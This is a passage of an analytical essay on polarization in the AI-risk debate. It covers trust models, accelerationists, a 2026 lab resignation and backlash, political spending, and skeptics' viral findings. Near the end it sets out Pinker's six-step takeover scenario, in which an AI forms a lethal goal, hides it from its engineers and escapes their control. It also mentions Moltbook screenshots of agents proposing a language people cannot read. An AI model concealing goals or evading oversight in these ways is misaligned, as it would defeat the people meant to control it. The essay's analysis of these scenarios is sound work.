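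They did not measure how common each of these is, and counts of shared papers can't reveal it. Two communities would write few papers together whether they despised each other, ignored each other, or got along well but studied different things.

### How distrust can split a community that shares its evidence

For beliefs about AI risk, the most important possibility is that each side sees the other's evidence and discounts it. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) built a mathematical model of a community in which this happens. Their motivating example was the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors who treat similar patients and read the same articles have come to regard one another as quacks or servants of the insurance industry.

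In a medical version of the model, doctors choose between an old treatment, which they know works 50% of the time, and a new one, which works either 60% or 40% of the time. The true figure is 60%. Each doctor assigns a probability to the new treatment being better. Those above 50% use it on ten patients and report the results honestly to everyone. Those below 50% use the old treatment, which produces no new information.

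Doctors trust their own results completely, but trust a colleague's less if the colleague's beliefs are far from their own. Let d be the gap between the two beliefs, and m a number that sets how fast trust falls with distance. The rule O'Connor and Weatherall use works out to

new belief = old belief + (1 − m × d) × (belief with full trust − old belief).

If m × d is 1 or more, the listener ignores the report.

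Take m = 2, so that doctors ignore anyone at least 50 points away. Ian starts at 70% and Jill at 30%. Ian tries the new treatment and it works for seven of his ten patients. That result is about five times as likely if the new treatment is better, so by Bayes' rule Ian rises to 92%. With full trust in him, Jill would rise to 68% and start using the treatment herself. But the gap between them is 0.4, so she moves only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 20% of the way:

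0.30 + 0.2 × (0.68 − 0.30) ≈ 0.38.

Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 54. Jill now ignores Ian, and she won't learn anything from her own patients because she gives them the old treatment. She will stay at 38% however much evidence Ian collects, unless a run of bad results moves his belief close enough to hers that she listens to him again.

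If Ian had been slightly less confident, starting at 60%, the same result would have taken him to 88% and Jill to 45%, close enough for her to keep listening to him. A second result like the first would have brought her just above 50%, and she would have begun her own trials.

O'Connor and Weatherall ran the model with groups of two to 20 scientists, varying many other settings. Without discounting, every group reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With discounting, 50% of runs ended in stable camps, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously because the settings affect them. When m was exactly 1, everyone eventually agreed, but it took two or three times as long as with full trust. Greater distrust also left more scientists with the false belief.

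Distrust is sometimes justified, and a group can do better if its members learn to ignore a biased source. In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954 that spread misleading results about smoking. An ethics researcher may have similar reasons to be wary of safety research from a company that sells AI. Some separation between the fields can also keep competing approaches alive. The danger in the model comes from people judging evidence by how far its author's conclusions are from their own.

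### Whether co-authorship can reveal distrust

Co-authorship measures contact between researchers, while the model is about their beliefs and trust. In the model, scientists split into camps even though they all see every result. A divided co-authorship network therefore doesn't prove that safety and ethics researchers distrust each other, and frequent collaboration wouldn't rule it out. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recorded what anyone believes about extinction.

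Even evidence of two firm camps of belief would not show what caused them. *Opinion polarization in human communities can emerge as a natural consequence* (Zafeiris, 2022) describes a different model, in which a person's beliefs depend on each other. In this model, people polarize when they receive new information, even if they never communicate directly.

An experiment could test for distrust itself. Researchers could show the same finding about AI risk to people from both communities, telling some that it came from their own side, others that it came from the other side, and the rest nothing about its source. Participants would estimate the probability of a defined catastrophe before and after reading the finding. If O'Connor and Weatherall's mechanism is at work, people should change their estimates less when they think the finding came from the other side, and this difference should be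 largest among those whose beliefs are furthest from that side's.

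## Accelerationists and the hardening of the camps in 2026

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, a community splits when people discount evidence from those they disagree with. In autumn 2026 accelerationists and AI safety advocates each accused the other of running a paid campaign, which gave their followers a reason to discount nearly everything the other side said.

### The accelerationists' own case

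"Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter users who were partly mocking effective altruism. Two of them, "Beff Jezos" and "bayeslord", set out the idea that July in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They started from a theory in physics that matter tends to organize itself into structures that are better at capturing and using up energy. They saw life, markets and AI as stages of this process, and argued that people should speed it up instead of resisting it. They distrusted central control because nobody can foresee which experiments will succeed, and they said they had no special loyalty to biological life.

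The physics doesn't support the conclusion, because a natural tendency can be bad for people, and a process that doesn't favor biological life could easily leave humans out. But accelerationists can argue from economics instead, as Marc Andreessen mostly did in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, argued that technology and free markets produce nearly all improvement in human life. He also argued that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

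A rough calculation shows when that argument works. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay costs 30 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than

30 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should oppose the delay even if it would remove the risk entirely, while someone who puts it at 20% should accept the delay even if it removes only a fiftieth of the risk. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for caution. Andreessen's argument therefore depends on the risk being small, so it can't be used to show that the risk is small.

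Accelerationists also argue that safety rules protect large companies from competition. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared the campaign for AI regulation to Prohibition in the United States, when Baptists supported the ban on alcohol out of conviction and bootleggers profited from it. His bootleggers are AI executives who want regulators to shut out their rivals. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP, names Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, as one of the loudest people making this case. For example, a $5 million safety audit would be trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a startup that has raised $10 million.

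Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms, as New York did in its RAISE Act, which covers only the largest developers. A danger can also be real even if a company would profit from a rule against it, just as alcohol was harmful even though bootleggers profited from Prohibition.

The label spread quickly. Andreessen and Tan added "e/acc" to their Twitter names, and Andreessen listed both pseudonymous authors among the "patron saints" of his manifesto. In December 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. Andreessen had argued for building faster long before 2022, so he probably adopted the label without changing his beliefs much.

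There is little evidence about how accelerationists form their beliefs. The surveys described earlier sampled AI researchers, forecasters and effective altruists. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether they wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, but not whose judgment they relied on. As eNCA points out, many prominent accelerationists make their fortunes from technology, so financial interest may influence them. But many safety researchers also earn their living from the position they defend.

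The e/acc label is unusually well suited to a network study because old copies of Twitter profiles show roughly when each person added it. Researchers could test whether people were more likely to add the label after accounts they followed had done so. They would also need a survey asking what those people believed beforehand, because adopting a label can signal friendship or taste as much as a change of mind.

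### A resignation and its aftermath

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior staff voiced fears in private that they toned down for the press. The next day, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

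The thread had 173 million views by September 25, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026). Lawmakers called for regulation, and the heads of several AI companies endorsed ways of pacing development. Johnston calls this a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding their views begin to voice them, and each person who speaks up makes it safer for the next. A preference cascade is nearly the opposite of an information cascade, because each new speaker adds information.

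Coxon's description of frightened executives who sound calm in public fits this explanation, but he is one witness with a strong opinion. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had already endorsed pacing in July, so many people were speaking openly before he resigned. People also had the same evidence to react to. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for slower development after AI agents had hacked outside companies. An anonymous survey of staff, conducted before and after such events, could show whether people had changed their minds or only what they were willing to say.

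The backlash reached the White House in about a week. On September 10 the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026). Days later President Donald Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and Basu (2026) described the attacks on "doomers" as increasingly personal in *I am the Hoax Buster*. On September 16 an X account linked to the Pentagon posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). Gold (2026) also reported on the post in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* and wrote that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

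The following week, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, report that the adviser accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families". The adviser also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as one of the movement's builders, though Amodei has said he isn't a member. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company also told the two reporters that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

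These attacks are clear evidence of affective polarization, meaning growing dislike between groups, but poor evidence of belief polarization, because nobody measured the same people's estimates of the risk before and after. Calling someone a cult member doesn't require any view about the probability of catastrophe. The dispute also has more than two sides. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes a range of competing factions, and OpenAI alone spans several. Its president, Greg Brockman, was a major funder of the main political group opposing strict AI rules, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing.

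### Two accusations of a paid campaign

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). An article on the conservative site RedState claimed that a public relations firm was involved, although Coxon denied having outside help (Smith, 2026, *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped*). Both Sacks and the site have a political interest in the accusation. Coxon said he left two months before his stock options were due to vest, which makes money an unlikely motive for resigning (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*). He could still have had professional help with publicity, which would explain how far his warning spread but wouldn't show that it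 was false or insincere.

Other critics targeted the safety organizations. In *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), staff at the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, compared AI safety evaluators to the "censorship industry" that they believe grew up around social media. They also objected to the politics of METR's head and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, which receives much of its money from the US government. Readers might reasonably want to know about such ties before trusting METR's judgment on policy, but the ties don't show any error in METR's measurements, which other researchers can check.

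Johnston made the same accusation against the other side. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation and identified dozens of accounts attacking AI safety advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult, and found that all nine spiked just after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, to Andreessen Horowitz, or to political groups funded by the AI industry.

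Johnston is also an interested party. He founded the Midas Project, an advocacy group that criticizes AI companies and owns Model Republic, the publication that ran his analysis. He does acknowledge that safety groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss the danger as industry hype.

His method can't show how much of the backlash the industry caused. He chose accounts because they took part in the backlash, so they are not a sample of everyone who was skeptical of Coxon. One would also expect a sudden spike if many people independently reacted to a thread with 173 million views. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen had already called concern about AI risk a cult and suggested that people who earn a living from it are bootleggers, so critics could repeat these arguments in 2026 without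 new instructions.

In November, Philip Dowdell traced redirected links for Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* and concluded that a marketing firm called Urban Legend had probably paid more than 80 influencers to promote articles about AI. Most of the articles were favorable to the industry, and some attacked "AI doomers". *WIRED* had earlier reported that the firm ran similar campaigns, which gives Dowdell's method some outside support. One post also disclosed that it was an advertisement. Urban Legend declined to comment.

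The AI campaigns had been running for more than a year, so they were not simply a response to Coxon. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or defended chip sales to China, and three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of AI. Dowdell's findings make it likely that someone paid for part of the hostility toward safety advocates, but they do not make it likely that payment explains the September outburst.

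### Whether organized messaging can be a cascade

A paid campaign can start an information cascade if readers mistake the posts for independent judgments and follow them. The campaign itself is not a cascade, because people who post for money aren't inferring anything from what others have said.

How much should a reader believe a chorus that may be paid? Suppose a reader starts at 50% on whether AI danger is a hoax. Each honest post reflects independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. But the reader thinks there is an even chance that one sponsor paid for all the posts, in which case they would all say "hoax" whatever the truth. After n posts that all say "hoax", the reader's belief should be

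(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ) / (1 + 0.5 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.3ⁿ).

| Posts, all saying "hoax" | Belief if every post is certainly honest | Belief if there is an even chance of one sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 57.8% |
| 3 | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 50.7% |

After the second post, further agreement makes the suspicious reader less convinced. If the posters were honest and had separate evidence, at least one would probably have disagreed by the tenth post, so unanimity suggests a sponsor. The same figures apply to unanimous warnings about catastrophe.

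This suspicion is reasonable when there is evidence of payment. If people suspect their opponents by default, accusations of bad faith can turn affective polarization into belief polarization.

### Political money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

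Stan puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the total for AI and cryptocurrency groups at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto, leaving $80 million for AI. The $80 million doesn't independently confirm Stan's figure, because Stan took the $79 million from a tracker that White runs. Sledge used federal election records and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries alone.

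The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. By Stan's count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, on the safety side, spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to another Democrat who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million on a Republican candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

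Safety money also came from outside Public First. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million over the election cycle. This figure may include some of the same spending as Stan's, so the two can't be added together. Curi also mentions that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long supported safety groups. It funded much of the research described earlier.

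The spending shows organized conflict but not partisan polarization, because both networks run one arm for each party. Leading the Future backed more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Public First's nonprofit arm launched a $15 million project in July to persuade conservatives to support safeguards.

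Money can also hide what politicians think. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he started donating because he feared candidates would stay silent to avoid attacks from a rich opponent. If he is right, each silent candidate makes the others think support for regulation is rarer than it is, a form of pluralistic ignorance caused by fear of punishment. Safety groups that oppose candidates for taking industry money could likewise make opposition to regulation look rarer than it is.

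### The dispute over stopping alone

People who agree that AI is dangerous also split over what to do about it. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander criticized a strategy he named "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to Alexander, its supporters claim that AI companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if their rivals continue, that those companies' employees should quit even if they work on safety, and that countries should restrict AI even if other countries race ahead.

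Alexander contrasts two broad plans. Plan A is a global pause, which he supports. Under Plan C, there is no pause, and the more careful companies try to stay ahead and use their lead to make a superhuman AI safe. He thinks Plan A would be better but probably won't happen. He argues that Plan C is more likely to fail if careful people leave the leading companies.

A simple model shows what is at stake. Let a be the chance of a global pause once people adopt SURA, and suppose that SURA raised that chance by Δa. Let s be the chance of survival with a pause, and c the chance without one if nobody adopts SURA. SURA is worth it if the amount by which it lowers c is less than

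Δa × (s − c) / (1 − a).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that SURA raises the chance of a pause from 10% to 15%, and that survival is 90% likely with a pause. If survival is 60% likely without a pause, SURA improves the overall odds of survival only if it lowers that 60% by less than about 1.8 percentage points. If survival is just 10% likely without a pause, SURA can lower that 10% by up to 4.7 points, nearly half, before it does more harm than good. People who think alignment is almost hopeless in a race therefore have much more reason to favor SURA.

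In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that much of humanity's hope may lie in Plan C, which he calls Alexander's best point. But he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans, and he thinks quitting and raising the alarm clearly does some good. He also says that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. That is a moral claim as well as a prediction, so better forecasts alone might not settle the dispute.

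According to Mowshowitz, Alexander also believes that effective altruists and rationalists, the community around LessWrong, have reached a consensus in favor of SURA. That claim is worth checking. In AE Studio's 2024 survey, most alignment researchers supported pausing or greatly slowing AI, but someone can want everyone to pause without wanting one company to stop alone. Anyone who judges the community by its most outspoken members could easily confuse the two positions.

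In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) offers a social explanation for Alexander's view. Buterin co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and in 2023 proposed "d/acc", a version of accelerationism that favors defensive technology. He argues that the Bay Area AI scene has moved from "large-coalition" thinking, which looks for rules that people with very different beliefs could follow, to "small-coalition" thinking, in which a trusted few must win. On this view, Plan C and patriotic accelerationism are much the same, since supporters of both think that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it first.

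Coxon had described the same reasoning at Anthropic. He said staff felt they had to build the technology because nobody else would act responsibly. If several companies reason this way, each speeds up because of the others, even though all of them might prefer to go slower.

But Buterin's comparison overlooks that under Plan C the careful companies would stop at the critical moment and spend their lead on safety, while a patriotic accelerationist might never stop. The stronger part of his objection is that rivals could not verify in advance that the companies intended to stop. Buterin is well informed, but his account of how the scene's thinking changed is a hypothesis in which he claims only medium confidence. Alexander could also have reached his conclusion from the arithmetic above, without changing whom he trusts.

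This dispute is not belief polarization, since two people with the same P(doom) can disagree about SURA. It also involves little affective polarization, since Buterin calls Alexander one of his heroes. The dispute does count against the view that the safety community agrees because its members copy one another.

### The public

In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast", according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted the government to protect workers.

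The parties differ by about 25 points on the speed of AI development, but a single poll can't show whether that gap is growing. Few respondents thought either party had an advantage on AI. Trump's attacks could widen the gap if Republicans take their view of the risk from him. A poll of the same people before and after September would test whether they did, especially if it also asked whether respondents had heard his remarks.

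Agreement about speed doesn't mean the public shares the AI safety community's estimates of catastrophe. A truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press worried most about losing his job. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, but people can oppose a data center because of its noise or electricity use without any view on extinction. Safety advocates who cite these results as support for their position risk misjudging the public, as the respondents in Epoch AI's survey did.

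## Skeptics of AI risk: viral findings and the Pinker–Alexander exchange

Many skeptics took no part in the political backlash of 2026 and are as wary of AI companies as safety advocates are. Their most developed argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while remaining under human control.

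Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers improve AI methods, companies build products from them, and organizations change how they work to use the products. Methods can improve quickly, but organizations rarely change quickly, especially those where mistakes can kill people, such as hospitals. Factory owners took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

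Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence automatically brings power. An AI system's power depends on the access people give it, which they can limit with audits, monitoring and fail-safes. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by an AI's own aims as speculative, and they want governments to prepare for many kinds of failure instead of restricting who can build AI.

Part of this case is testable, and the evidence so far is mixed. Todd noted that AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or growth, which fits slow adoption. But AI companies are early users of AI, and METR's study of Anthropic suggests that delays elsewhere in the economy have not held back AI research.

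In a guide to their thesis that September, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean small or predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a system much closer to full human ability existed, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether one will arrive soon.

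The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the opposing view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each claim combines a direction with a speed and a scale, so a skeptic can accept the direction and reject the rest. Williams thinks skeptics should not dismiss the view as charlatanry, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. This deference is modest because it gives a reason to examine the view but not to adopt it.

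Skeptics also differ from the people who attacked Jacob Coxon after his resignation from Anthropic. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's timetable and argued that constant talk of the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. But Marcus also corrected false stories about Coxon's career and valued the resignation thread as testimony about what people inside the companies think.

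### How repetition makes a claim believable

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a claim can gain credibility just by circulating, a process they called an availability cascade. People judge how common or likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. When many people repeat a claim, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible, so still more people repeat it. Some people repeat the claim because they take others' statements as information, and others because they would lose approval if they doubted it in public.

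In an ordinary information cascade, Carol reasons correctly from what Ann and Bob have said, but in an availability cascade, someone may see the same claim ten times and forget that all ten mentions came from one source. Activists and companies can exploit this by keeping a vivid example in the news. Kuran and Sunstein blamed such cascades for several exaggerated health scares, but acknowledged that they can also draw attention to real, neglected dangers.

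Checking a claim early could stop it from spreading this way. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Visibility Outpaces Verification*, studied how soon people ask for evidence in online discussions of AI agents. They collected 865 threads posted between January 1 and February 6, 2026, on two Reddit forums, r/moltbook, which hosted speculation about a social network for AI agents, and r/openclaw, which was mostly for people running agent software. They counted a thread as having a verification cue if any comment contained a web address or a word or phrase such as "source", "proof" or "I checked". They counted it as having "high visibility" if its score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes, was in the top quarter for its forum.

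According to the abstract, verification in popular threads was "significantly delayed or entirely absent". The detailed results support the delay but not the absence, since popular threads were more likely than others to have a verification cue. On r/moltbook, 33% of popular threads had one, compared with 16% of the others, and on r/openclaw the shares were 54% and 35%. Among the r/moltbook threads that had a cue, the first one arrived after a median of 4.2 hours in popular threads and about 20 minutes in the rest.

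Even the delay may say little about how skeptical readers were. Most quiet threads die within an hour or so, so a cue in one of them has to arrive early if it arrives at all. A popular thread keeps attracting comments, and some of its first cues come late. Combining the study's figures shows how many of *all* the r/moltbook threads had a cue by a given time:

| Time since the post | High-visibility threads (112) | Other threads (336) |
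|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9% | 12% |
| 6 hours | 19% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 27% | 15% |
| Any time in the study | 33% | 16% |

The small difference after one hour could easily be chance, and by six hours popular threads were ahead. These figures do not suggest that popularity discouraged people from checking.

The study has other limits, most of which Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge. Its keyword matching misses sarcasm and technical objections and counts any link as evidence. On r/openclaw the median delay was zero hours in both groups, which suggests that automated messages containing links triggered many of the matches. The threads averaged about two comments each, and a score of 3 was enough for high visibility on r/openclaw, so the study doesn't show what happens to a claim that reaches millions of people. Shi and DiFranzo propose an experiment that would test whether popularity changes what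 readers believe by showing people the same claim with different levels of apparent popularity and with evidence arriving early, late or never.

### Two findings that skeptics liked

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. The models did well on small and medium versions, but their accuracy fell to zero on large ones. They also wrote less working as the puzzles neared that size, and giving them the solution procedure for one puzzle hardly helped.

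Many people repeated this as proof that AI cannot reason. Marcus asked in a headline whether it was a knockout blow for large language models. Within about a week Alex Lawsen, who worked at Open Philanthropy, posted a reply written with Anthropic's Claude. Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three under the rules Apple used. Apple had still scored the models as failing those puzzles. Lawsen also argued that some answers were too long for the models to write out. Moving a tower of 15 discs from one peg to another, for example, takes 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves.

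Lawsen had written the reply partly as a joke and soon warned that it contained mistakes, but people were already sharing it as a refutation. In July 2025, a Spanish team repeated two of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and the results partly supported both sides. Models solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs. But they still failed on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with around eight discs, although eight discs take only 255 moves, which fit easily within the length limit.

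Accuracy can collapse suddenly even when a model is reasoning. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 255 moves without error 77% of the time, 1,023 moves (ten discs) 36% of the time, and 32,767 moves practically never. The Apple study found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it was poor evidence about later ones, which have solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.

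The second finding came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab, whose report *The GenAI Divide* reached the press in August 2025. *Fortune* reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and some news outlets linked the figure to a fall in technology shares that week. *The GenAI Divide* drew on interviews with people at 52 organizations, a survey of 153 business leaders, and a review of about 300 public AI projects.

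For AI tools built for a specific business task, the report found that 60% of organizations had considered one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a measurable benefit. The 95% therefore includes companies that never tried a pilot. Among those that did, the success rate was 25%. About 40% of organizations had put general chatbots into use, and employees at most companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work.

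Critics raised these problems within days, but the figure remained a standard talking point for months. It came from NANDA, a project that develops infrastructure for AI agents, not from AI skeptics. The report recommended buying systems that learn from experience, which is close to what NANDA promotes. Skeptics who discount optimistic claims from interested parties had equal reason to be careful with this one.

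### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a network meant for AI agents to post on and people only to watch. Screenshots soon spread of agents founding a religion, calling for the end of humanity, and proposing a language that people could not read. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook the most incredible "takeoff-adjacent" thing he had seen recently, meaning that it resembled the start of runaway AI improvement.

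Harlan Stewart of MIRI investigated three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication. Two led to the accounts of people marketing messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. On February 2 the security company Wiz reported that the network's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. Nothing prevented a person from posting as an agent. Many agents really were posting, but an alarming message did not show what an AI would write without human prompting.

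All three corrections began within about two weeks. Nobody seems to have measured how many people who saw each claim also saw its correction, so it is hard to say how much false belief remained. Three famous cases also can't show which camp is more careless. However, a MIRI employee debunked a story that would have helped MIRI's argument, which counts in the safety community's favor.

### The Pinker–Alexander exchange

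On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker on X to a public debate. Pinker had doubted AI extinction scenarios in print since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling such debates a spectator sport that rewards clever remarks and depends on who is in the audience. Alexander (2026) replied in October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that debates were bad for finding the truth, but said he had proposed one because "I think your public writing on this topic has been dishonorable".

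Much of the quarrel was about how each side explained the other's beliefs. Alexander accused Pinker of making or spreading claims that people feared AI because they were male, or that they should not be trusted because they led unconventional lives. Pinker replied that he had criticized only ideas, not people. But he had earlier given a partly social explanation. In a passage that the economist Tyler Cowen posted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker wrote that the people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was starting with a few assumptions and adding one doubtful step after another.

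Alexander attributed Pinker's position to stubbornness. He quoted Pinker doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much, and pointed out that each new generation of models had then done what earlier ones could not. In 2022, for example, Pinker and Marcus were among several scholars who discussed GPT-3 by email with Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson recalled that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. All of them had seen the same model, so the disagreement came from how they interpreted it.

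This record is a good reason to discount Pinker's forecasts of AI progress. It is weaker evidence against his views on extinction risk, because a person can be wrong about how capable AI will become and right that people will control it. Alexander also selected the quotations himself.

The letters did contain direct arguments. Pinker holds that intelligence is a set of mechanisms that are good at some problems and bad at others, and that no amount of it can replace observation and experiment. Alexander replied that his case needs only the commonsense claim that newer models are smarter than older ones and will eventually be smarter than people. He added that abilities tend to rise together, in animals as well as in AI systems. He thus answered the claim that intelligence cannot be compared, but not Pinker's point about experiments. An AI that had to test a weapon or a machine in the real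 world would need time and equipment, and people might notice.

### Six steps to extinction

Pinker (2026) answered at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. He began with the ending of *AI 2027* in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He suggested that *AI 2027* predicted doom in 2027, "about six weeks from now". That confuses the arrival of superhuman AI with the killing, which the passage Pinker quoted places in mid-2030.

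Pinker then listed six things that would all have to happen, according to a condensed Chinese translation of the essay (Pinker, 2026, *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*). Someone would have to build a superhuman AI, and it would have to form the goal of killing everyone. The AI would have to hide this goal from its engineers, escape their control, and obtain the means to kill more than eight billion people, including those on remote islands and in submarines. It would also have to defeat resistance from governments, armies and defensive AI systems, and carry out the whole plan without a serious mistake. For the combined probability to reach 30%, each step must have a probability of about 82%, since 0.82⁶ ≈ 0.30.

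The arithmetic is correct, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have already happened. That makes 82% less demanding than it sounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance AI becomes so capable that each of the last five steps is 95% likely, and a 60% chance that it doesn't, which makes each of them 20% likely. Looked at alone, every step then has a probability of

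0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%.

Multiplying five such steps as if they were independent gives 3%. The true probability of all five is

0.4 × 0.95⁵ + 0.6 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 31%.

The steps succeed or fail together because they all depend on how far AI outmatches people. Pinker's list also leaves out routes in which an AI kills people without aiming to, though his essay mentions one, in which waste heat from an AI's factories boils the oceans. But the calculation shows where Alexander's estimate is vulnerable, since anyone who gives 30% has to believe that an AI able to outmatch everyone is fairly likely and that almost nothing would stop it once it existed.

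Pinker also called such estimates "moods with decimal points", as quoted in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the exchange. Pinker returned to the theme four days later on the podcast of Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine (Shermer, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*). The criticism applies equally to very low estimates, since a skeptic's one in a million is no easier to derive. Robbins noticed that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

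### When the origin of a belief counts against it

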